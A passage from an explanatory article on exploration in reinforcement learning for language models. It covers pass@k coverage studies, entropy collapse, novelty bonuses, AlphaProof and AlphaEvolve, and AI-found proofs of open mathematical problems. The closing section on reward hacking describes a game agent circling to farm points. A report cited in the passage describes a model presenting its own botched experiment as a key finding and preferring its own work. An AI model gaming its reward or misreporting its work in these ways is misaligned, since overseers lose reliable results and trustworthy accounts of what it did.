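| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the base model did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%), but the trained model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had found the reverse. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do.

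Five problems in 100 is weak evidence for that. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it will fail 64 times in a row about half the time, so it may just have been unlucky on some of the five. Even without relevant training, the model gained three mathematics problems and lost three. If every problem that changed had been equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. The two kinds of search question together show ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. That is more convincing, but it comes from one model and a small training set.

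Zhai and colleagues define an expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Hardly any training could meet that definition if taken literally, because a language model gives some probability to every response. Their explanation is also more modest than their conclusion, since they think training shifted probability towards search strategies that the base model already had and towards better use of the paragraphs it found.

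The evidence for reinforcement learning is stronger in the comparison with imitation. After supervised fine-tuning on example searches for the same 200 questions, the model solved three dependent-search problems it had missed before, but no longer solved seven others. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. The fine-tuned model's searches were also much less varied. In 64 attempts at a problem, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

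### Fewer strategies, and some unfamiliar ones

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both rising and falling coverage within one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) on the same mathematics problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, Qwen3's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen3's training reversed the direction in which its coverage changed on a set of programming problems.

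Training can produce both results just by changing how often the model uses strategies it already has. Suppose the base model uses a certain strategy in one of every 10,000 attempts, and the strategy always works. The model then has about a 10% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the strategy's probability to 1%, the model will almost certainly solve the problem in the same number of attempts. Coverage rises when many test problems need rare strategies that training rewarded, and falls when many need strategies that training made less likely. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this in their simplified model, where training never adds a strategy.

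They also looked for changes of strategy in real solutions. For each of 240 questions, they collected 16 responses from Qwen3 before training and 16 after, and a language model grouped the responses by their main idea. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one coding problem, the program had to find places where one pattern of text occurred close to another. All 16 base responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which repeatedly halves the list it is searching.

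The 12.7% may include strategies the base model already used. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its attempts, 16 attempts have a 44% chance of missing it, so a second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first. Binary search is a standard technique in programming textbooks, so it was almost certainly in the model's pretraining data, and the model learned when to use it during reinforcement learning.

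Most of these studies used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and trained them fairly briefly. Each of Cheng and colleagues' runs produced less than a third as many responses as the run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose base model has 671 billion parameters. A larger model may already solve more of the test problems, which leaves less room for improvement, but it also has more skills that it could combine.

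How a model is trained before reinforcement learning may also matter. ProRL, for example, started with a model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In a 2026 study described by Qu, Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining, which improved both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k. When they fine-tuned the models on examples first, reinforcement learning tended to concentrate the models' answers instead.

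## Can language models be made to explore more widely?

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the solutions that a model samples, and most models sample a narrower range as training goes on. Researchers usually track this with the model's entropy, averaged over the tokens of its responses. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for departing from the base model. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and kept falling towards zero, a pattern called entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The last 1,600 steps added less than 7% of the accuracy gain.

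### Does low entropy stop improvement?

Accuracy and entropy moved together so closely that Cui and colleagues could describe them with one formula:

R = −a × e^H + b

R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. If a is 10 and b is 50, accuracy is 23% at an entropy of 1, 34% at an entropy of 0.5, and at most 40%, when entropy is zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy 200 steps later with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

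Entropy falls because training mostly rewards what the model already prefers. Suppose a model begins a solution by factorising 90% of the time and by substituting 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If factorising earns more and training raises its probability to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If substituting earns more and its probability rises to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50. The general rule for one training step is roughly

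change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π, A)

where η is the size of the step, π is the probability of each possible token and A is its advantage. The covariance, Cov, is positive when likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages. They usually do, because a base model's favourite continuations are right more often than its unusual ones. Penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy too.

A close fit doesn't prove that low entropy causes the plateau. Entropy and performance both change quickly and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if something else stopped the improvement, such as a shortage of problems the model could still learn from. Cui and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be universal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to an experiment in which training a model directly to lower its entropy improved its performance.

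*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, November 2026) posed a more direct challenge by comparing six training methods on two Qwen2.5 models. The methods' ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One drove entropy nearly to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the larger model trained with it still solved 71% of MATH-500, compared with 77% for the best method. In all 12 trained models, incorrect responses had a higher average entropy than correct ones, so entropy also falls when a model simply makes fewer mistakes. The covariance rule held up better. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints 95.5% of the time, excluding one run that broke down.

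Yu and colleagues ran each method only once per model, on 8,000 problems, so small differences between methods mean little. But they grouped correct solutions by strategy, and every trained model they could measure used a narrower range of correct strategies than before training. Better exploration should prevent that loss, which can't be distinguished from harmless loss by measuring average entropy.

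### Keeping the choice of tokens open

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, but it easily raises entropy too much. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a plain bonus often made models write incoherent text. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that accuracy in mathematics was worse both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that the bonus becomes more fragile as reasoning gets longer. Qwen2.5-7B chooses among 152,064 tokens at each step, but on average fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million. At every step, the bonus pushes probability towards all the others, which mostly make no sense in context. If nonsensical tokens end up with a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, a 100-token response avoids them 90% of the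 time, but a 4,000-token response avoids them only 2% of the time. Once the model picks one, every later step builds on the mistake. Making the bonus weak enough to prevent this may leave it with almost no effect.

Their alternative, Info-GRPO, varies whole solutions instead of single tokens. For half of the 16 responses to each training question, the prompt includes an extra line with a random seed, such as a number from 1 to 10. Training encourages low entropy in these responses and, more weakly, high entropy in the others. The model can then associate different seeds with different approaches and still be confident within each one. Using the same number of responses per question as GRPO, Info-GRPO raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.9 to 4.0 points for three models, but by only 0.2 points for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B.

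Other remedies loosen the limits on each update. GRPO usually stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% higher than when the model wrote the response. A token at 1% can therefore rise only to about 1.2% before the model writes new responses, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO raises the limit to 28%. To get from 1% to 50%, a token needs at least 22 rounds of new responses under GRPO's limit and 16 under DAPO's. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the limit on increases lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. Developers can therefore steer entropy with these two settings alone. But *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that although the looser upper limit kept entropy from collapsing, accuracy still stalled later.

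Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to them. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, lists average scores for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5: 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with the looser limit, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points.

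### Paying for novelty

Count bonuses are hard to apply to whole solutions because a long solution almost never appears twice word for word. Yuda Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 to count final answers instead, since models give only a limited number of different answers to most mathematics problems. One of their methods gives a UCB-style bonus to answers the model has rarely given to the same question, and another penalises repeated answers within a batch. They reported higher accuracy and less loss of variety with both. But counting final answers treats two very different solutions as the same if they end in the same number.

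Jens Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty in the model's internal activity. A list of numbers φ summarises the activity for one response, and the bonus is

√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ)

where the matrix Σ records which directions earlier responses have covered. If responses fell into completely separate kinds, this would reduce to the familiar count bonus, 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier responses of the same kind. With real responses, which overlap, a solution earns less if it resembles many earlier ones.

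A model can also get a novelty bonus by writing unusual nonsense. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the bonus only to correct answers. The bonus is 1 minus the response's similarity to its closest match among the other responses to the same question. If all six responses to an easy question are correct, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO alone, but the bonus still favours the most unusual one.

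When all six fail, ExTra takes the partial solution that the model wrote with the lowest average entropy and later generates new endings for it, much as Go-Explore returns to a promising place before exploring further. This assumes that a model is less uncertain when its reasoning is on the right track. In a test on 600 partial solutions, the correlation was weak (−0.23), though stronger than for 20 alternative measures.

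On Qwen3-1.7B, ExTra raised average pass@1 from GRPO's 47.1% to 52.0%, and pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone produced most of these gains. New endings alone raised pass@1 by 0.9 points but lowered pass@16 by 1.2, probably because they kept the model near paths it was already likely to take. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method raised pass@1 by only 1.0 points and pass@16 by 2.6.

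### Rewarding a set of attempts

GRPO scores each response separately, so the eighth copy of a correct solution earns as much as the first. A pass@k objective rewards a response for what it adds to a set of k attempts, which is something only if it is correct and the others are all wrong. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that the others all fail is

(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 8, this is 93% for a problem the model solves in 1% of its attempts, and under 1% for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

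*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) refined an earlier method of this kind by subtracting an average from each response's score, which made the training signal less noisy. Compared with the earlier method, this improved pass@256 across five benchmarks by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% on Llama 3.2 3B.

A pass@k objective doesn't measure whether the attempts differ in approach. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the average reward of a set of responses by the diversity of their strategies. A language model judges this diversity by sorting the responses into groups. Suppose diversity is the number of strategies divided by the number of responses. Four correct responses that share one strategy score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, while four responses that each use a different strategy score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 if two are correct.

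A failed attempt can therefore become more likely if it adds a new strategy to a set that otherwise does well. This could help with strategies that take practice, such as using aircraft in StarCraft II. But the method depends on the judge, which may count superficial variety as a new strategy. Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on mathematics tests.

### Separating the explorer from the final model

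Exploration during training can damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Punjwani and Goldblum (October 2026) added a novelty bonus directly to DAPO in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, using random network distillation on the model's internal activity. The resulting model was slightly less accurate in mathematics than one trained with DAPO alone, and it scored lower on general tests than the base model.

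They then moved the bonus to a separate copy of the model:

1. Train a copy, the explorer, with a reward for correct answers and a bonus for novel correct ones.
2. Keep the explorer's correct solutions, discard any that are too long or repetitive, and choose the shortest for each problem, up to 500 in all.
3. Fine-tune the original model, the student, on these solutions.
4. Train the student by ordinary reinforcement learning, without the bonus.
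5. Start the next round from the improved student.

Several explorers can work in parallel. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral 3 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4% / 73.8% | 61.1% / 79.9% | 28.0% / 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6% / 74.6% | 62.6% / 81.1% | 29.6% / 60.1% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% / 74.4% | 62.2% / 80.8% | 29.2% / 59.2% |
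| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3% / 76.2% | 63.6% / 82.8% | 30.9% / 62.4% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% / 77.8% | 64.7% / 84.5% | 32.2% / 64.6% |
| Separate explorer, several rounds | 51.8% / 83.0% | 66.5% / 87.6% | 34.8% / 72.6% |

Every trained model except the longer DAPO run received 300 reinforcement learning updates in total. The explorers and the student shared that total, so more reinforcement learning can't explain the gain. The student also received brief fine-tuning, which the 300 updates don't include. On Qwen3-1.7B, leaving out either the filtering or the student's own reinforcement learning lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 to just below DAPO's.

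When Punjwani and Goldblum replaced random network distillation with a bonus adapted from Tuyls and colleagues, one round still beat the longer DAPO run on Qwen3-1.7B, 48.1% to 47.3%. The separation seems to matter more than the exact measure of novelty. DeepSeek had used a similar separation when it built R1 partly from R1-Zero's best solutions. But Punjwani and Goldblum's runs each used only about 19,200 responses, compared with roughly 5.3 million for R1-Zero, and nobody knows whether the advantage would last in a run that long.

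### Problems that no attempt solves

None of these rewards can reinforce a correct solution that the model never writes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore use solutions from a teacher model. They give the model up to 256 attempts at each training problem, three times over. The teacher then writes solutions for 20 to 43 problems that the model solved only after many attempts or not at all. Fine-tuning on these solutions is meant to produce a few successes for GRPO to reinforce. The model then trains with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and the cycle repeats twice.

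Across five models and three sets of problems, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The total number of unsolved problems across the five models fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 problems that their base models had missed, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain a net gain of 188.

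The size of the gain is less certain. An appendix lists three scores for the trained models as ten points lower than the main table does, and with those figures the average gain would be 7.8 points. Some of the base models also scored strangely low. A Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and 16.7% with 256, although DeepSeek had reported 86% accuracy. The tests may have cut off its long reasoning, in which case some of the improvement could come from learning to finish sooner. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR had the higher pass@256 on two of the three sets.

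Cai and colleagues did not test a model that learned from the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They also did not give the two methods equal computing power, and finding the model's limits takes many attempts.

The method is best described as a return to demonstrations, with exploration used to choose where to add them. Like DAgger, it gets a teacher's help where the learner fails, so it needs only 60 to 103 solutions per model over the three rounds. The new strategies still come from the teacher, which works for an AIME problem that a stronger model can solve. For an unsolved problem, which has no teacher, developers could use the same approach only with easier related problems or with solutions that the model's own explorers had found.

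### Which gains hold up?

Results for the methods that control entropy vary between tests. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, each method averaged 39.3%, below GRPO's 41.2%. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, KL-Cov had the best average on the 7-billion-parameter model, but the Clip-Cov run's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses reached the length limit.

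In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested an entropy-based bonus and Tuyls and colleagues' bonus on a Qwen2.5 model. Both led to less varied solutions than plain GRPO, whether variety was measured by comparing sentences or equations. Their own method, which sometimes promotes words such as "However" where the model is uncertain how to continue, beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 2.8 points on average. But the component that chooses the words was first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, an advantage the other methods did not have. Developers of a new method also have little reason to tune competing methods carefully, so the two bonuses' poor results in this retest are not conclusive.

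The separate explorer has the best support so far, because it improved three models with a fixed number of updates and also beat a much longer ordinary run. Info-GRPO also had a fair comparison on four models, although one hardly improved. Most of the other gains are modest or come from one or two models. Nearly all the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and were trained on mathematics, so it is uncertain how much these methods would help a frontier model on other tasks.

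### Exploration within a conversation

A model can also explore without changing its parameters, by using results from earlier in the same conversation. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues described bandit problems in text to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and let them choose the arms. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of each arm's results that a separate program had calculated. Otherwise the models often settled on one arm too early, as a greedy learner does, or kept choosing among the arms almost evenly.

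Thomas Schmied and colleagues found similar greediness in Google's Gemma 2 models in 2025. The models often worked out which arm a UCB rule would choose but then picked the greedy one. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made them explore more. Allen Nie and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to imitate the recorded choices of a UCB algorithm. Small models trained this way explored better than larger models without this training.

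All of these models are now well behind the best ones. A current model that can run code could write UCB1 in a few lines and follow it. But UCB1 needs a list of options to choose from, and a model looking for a new proof has to come up with the options first.

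## Have AI systems found proofs that no person had written down?

Most experiments on exploration in language models use problems that people have already solved. Open problems are a harder test, because the solution can't be in the model's training data. By December 2026, AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The companies behind these systems have published little about how they trained them. Google DeepMind has published much more about AlphaProof, an earlier program that Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

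### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Proving a theorem in Lean resembles a single-player game. The state is the list of goals still to prove. An action is a tactic, a command that simplifies a goal, splits it or applies a known theorem. Lean rejects any invalid tactic, and the proof is complete when no goals remain.

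Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One tactic splits this into a goal for even n and a goal for odd n, and a program must prove both. If n = 2k, the sum is 2(2k² + k), and if n = 2k + 1, it is 2(2k + 1)(k + 1). Both are even, so the theorem holds.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. They pretrained a network on code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from Lean proofs that people had written. Few competition-style problems existed in Lean, so they used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about one million problems from ordinary mathematical language. It produced about 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 versions of each problem. Reinforcement learning then repeated this cycle:

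1. The program picks a statement and tries to prove or disprove it.
2. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search like AlphaZero's uses both to decide which sequences of tactics to try.
3. Lean runs each tactic and returns either the new goals or an error.
4. If the search completes a proof, the program adds it to the training data. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher.
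5. Training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics that worked, and the next search starts from the improved network.

Gemini translated only about 60% of a set of test problems correctly on its first try. A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training because it is usually still a precise statement, and if the mistake makes it false, AlphaProof can learn from disproving it. Nobody had written down most of the proofs that AlphaProof found in training, but mainly because nobody had posed the statements.

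On the hardest problems every attempt may fail, which leaves the network with nothing to learn from. AlphaProof then does extra training on the specific problem. A language model writes many variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and the program runs the same cycle on them. For a proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, useful variants would be that it is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. The program proves the easier variants first, and what the network learns from them can help it prove the original problem.

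DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People translated the six problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five of 609 contestants had solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the two programs together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal standard. The programs needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants had nine hours for all six. AlphaProof did not solve either of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

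The people who set Olympiad problems already have solutions, so AlphaProof's result did not extend human mathematics. The result showed that AlphaGo Zero's method works outside board games when a program can check every step. However, AlphaProof also needed human proofs to start from and human problems to practise on.

### Searching with a fixed model

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, explores by changing computer programs. A person supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the changed program and, if the result is good enough, adds the program to an archive of examples for the model to use later. The archive also keeps some lower-scoring programs that differ from the rest, so the search doesn't narrow to one design too early.

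The language model's parameters never change. AlphaEvolve stores everything it learns about a problem in its archive, much as Go-Explore's archive stored promising places in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49 at this size. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because a program can divide a large matrix into 16 blocks, treat each block as a single number, and repeat the process within the blocks. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds take about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

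No record of human mathematics contained this method, and the model was not trained on the problem. The discovery came from the model's knowledge of programming and mathematics, combined with a search that tested each idea and built on the best ones. The model stayed fixed during the search, though its earlier training probably included reinforcement learning.

### Hundreds of open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by a model not available to the public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover about 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues judge at least three results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

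Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. A program can sometimes find a counterexample by testing huge numbers of candidates, with little insight into the problem. It can't prove a statement about infinitely many cases by testing them one at a time, so brute-force testing doesn't explain most of the results.

Some counterexamples need new ideas too. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, given the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. Testing arrangements of points one by one would not have worked, because the conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows without limit. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and reported that human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. In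 *A Discovery by Accident?*, the blogger vzocca argues that every technique in the proof already existed and only the combination was new.

### Combining methods and inventing them

Leech and colleagues describe a similar case in the October release. The Riemann hypothesis is about certain zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge that narrows along the strip. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side.

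The paper includes a new sieve, a tool for filtering whole numbers, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one assessment that there was "nothing much" original in it. They also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So a proof can rely mostly on known methods and still establish a result that experts thought was out of reach.

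The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to involve more invention. A unique game is a puzzle in which a solver gives each point in a network one of several colours. Each link has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard, which roughly means infeasible for large networks, to distinguish puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. The conjecture implies that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is NP-hard.

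Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the proof the evening it was released. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), published her text messages to him in *The Mathocalypse*. Proofs in this area typically rely on a code, a redundant way of writing information that lets a program detect errors by checking only a few places. Moshkovitz called the code in this proof "alien craziness". She wrote that the model had invented a completely new code with a strange recursive construction, and that it was neither of the two she would have expected.

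Moshkovitz's judgement carries weight because she knew the earlier attempts, but it was a first impression. Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. Moshkovitz also found the paper almost unreadable without help from AI. She found many of its citations confusing or irrelevant, which makes it hard to tell what the proof takes from earlier work. She still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

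According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists who were making progress on the same problem hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it could consult a suitable source of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most specialists expected the answer to be no, but in October the model proved that it is yes. That month it also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this for whole numbers since 1970, and had hoped to extend it by using equations to pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions. Nobody managed to do that, and the model's proof avoids the step.

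On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version of it. He had found the proof with the company's models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. This length is a poor measure of originality, because a formal proof must also include any known results it needs that Lean's library lacks.

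Proofs that combine known methods are weaker evidence for exploration during training than proofs that use new ones. A language model is trained on text from far more fields than any one mathematician has studied, so it may connect two of them simply because both were in its training data. Abreu and colleagues' models, which learned only by imitation, could sometimes combine facts in this way. A new code for the Unique Games proof is harder to explain as a combination of known facts. But the model could have developed the code while working on the problem, by trying ideas and rejecting the ones that failed.

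### Research without a proof checker

Models do worse on open-ended research tasks whose answers no program can check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported how six recent models performed on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

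In an earlier round of the test, with 11 tasks, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Rerunning the experiment with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake. In general, the models taking the test suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

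A likely explanation is that the model got no signal that its first attempt had failed. When Lean rejects a proof, a model has to try something else. But a badly designed experiment still produces numbers, and a model can write a plausible report about them.

The comparison with mathematics isn't exact, though. Epoch AI tested publicly available models on a small set of tasks from one organisation, while OpenAI used an internal model for its October release. The graders also looked for reliable professional work, and a model that falls short of that can still occasionally have an original idea. In mathematics, OpenAI could publish the 372 problems on which its model made progress and set aside more than 3,600 others, whereas an employer needs nearly every task done well.

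### Where did the new proofs come from?

The new proofs go beyond the written record, because nobody had solved these problems before. It doesn't follow that the models learned to solve them from their own experience, as Silver and Sutton's argument would predict. The ability could also have come from pretraining, from search while the model was answering, or from the people who worked with it. For its October release, OpenAI has disclosed very different amounts about each:

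| Possible source | What OpenAI disclosed | What would help to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration during training | Nothing specific | The base model's results on the same problems |
| Knowledge from pretraining | Nothing specific | A search of the training text for the main steps of each proof |
| Search while answering | Average computing per result, and ten summaries of reasoning | Results with much less and much more computing |
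| Human guidance | Most results came from one prompt to one agent; prompts for ten results | Every prompt, and a record of any help along the way |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used for a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most intensive service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this as 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. At 20,000 tokens per approach, a model could try 250 approaches in 5 million tokens. Much of the exploration behind these proofs may therefore have happened after training.

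The ten summaries can't show how that search went, because they condense the model's attempts at each problem and leave out the full reasoning. An earlier release of ten major results in August had the same limitation. Willison (2026) notes that the walkthrough OpenAI published then was a model's reconstruction of reasoning that the company kept private. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success.

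Human guidance probably played a small part in most of the October results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. People still chose the 4,000 problems and stated them precisely, which is part of research. The result about the outer eighths of the strip was an exception to the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more computing.

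People had a larger role in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert who points a model to a promising approach can save it a great deal of searching, even if the model then does nearly all the work.

Separating the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning is harder, because only the developers have the base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three OpenAI researchers explain that their gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad came from general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without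 formal proof tools. So reinforcement learning clearly contributed to OpenAI's mathematical models, but the company has not said how much.

A developer could measure this by giving the base model the same problems and many attempts at each, as in the pass@k studies. The comparison would be more reliable with formal proofs than it was on AIME, because a lucky guess can't pass Lean's checks. Suppose the base model would find a certain proof once in 10,000 three-hour runs. Reinforcement learning would then have cut the search from 30,000 hours to three. That would be a huge practical gain, but the ability would not be new by the strictest of the earlier definitions. If the base model failed even at the separate steps of the proof, the case for a new ability would be much stronger. The test would be expensive for all 372 problems but feasible for a few.

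Developers now have better tools for applying AlphaProof's kind of training to research mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic used many AI agents to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, and that by November the same job took 30 hours. Fast translation could supply research-level statements with a reliable reward, much as Gemini's 80 million statements did for school competitions. OpenAI did not indicate in its October announcement whether it had trained its model this way.

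## What goes wrong when the reward is flawed or missing?

Lean rejects invalid proofs, so a program rewarded only for proofs that Lean accepts can't score with a wrong one. Few other rewards are as reliable. When a score doesn't match what its designers wanted, exploration can lead a program to raise the score in ways the designers would never have accepted, which researchers call reward hacking.

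A classic example is the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to maximize the game's score, which the program's developers had assumed would reflect success in the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program's average score was 20% higher than human players'. A program trained to imitate human players would have raced normally, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish.

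### Why wider search finds more flaws

Suppose the warehouse cart's clock stops when a scanner on the shelf reads the label on the box. The scanner can also read labels in the next aisle, so a cart that dumps its box there records a time of 8 seconds, better than the 10 seconds through the curtain. The chance that an exploring cart finds the trick at least once depends on how widely it searches:

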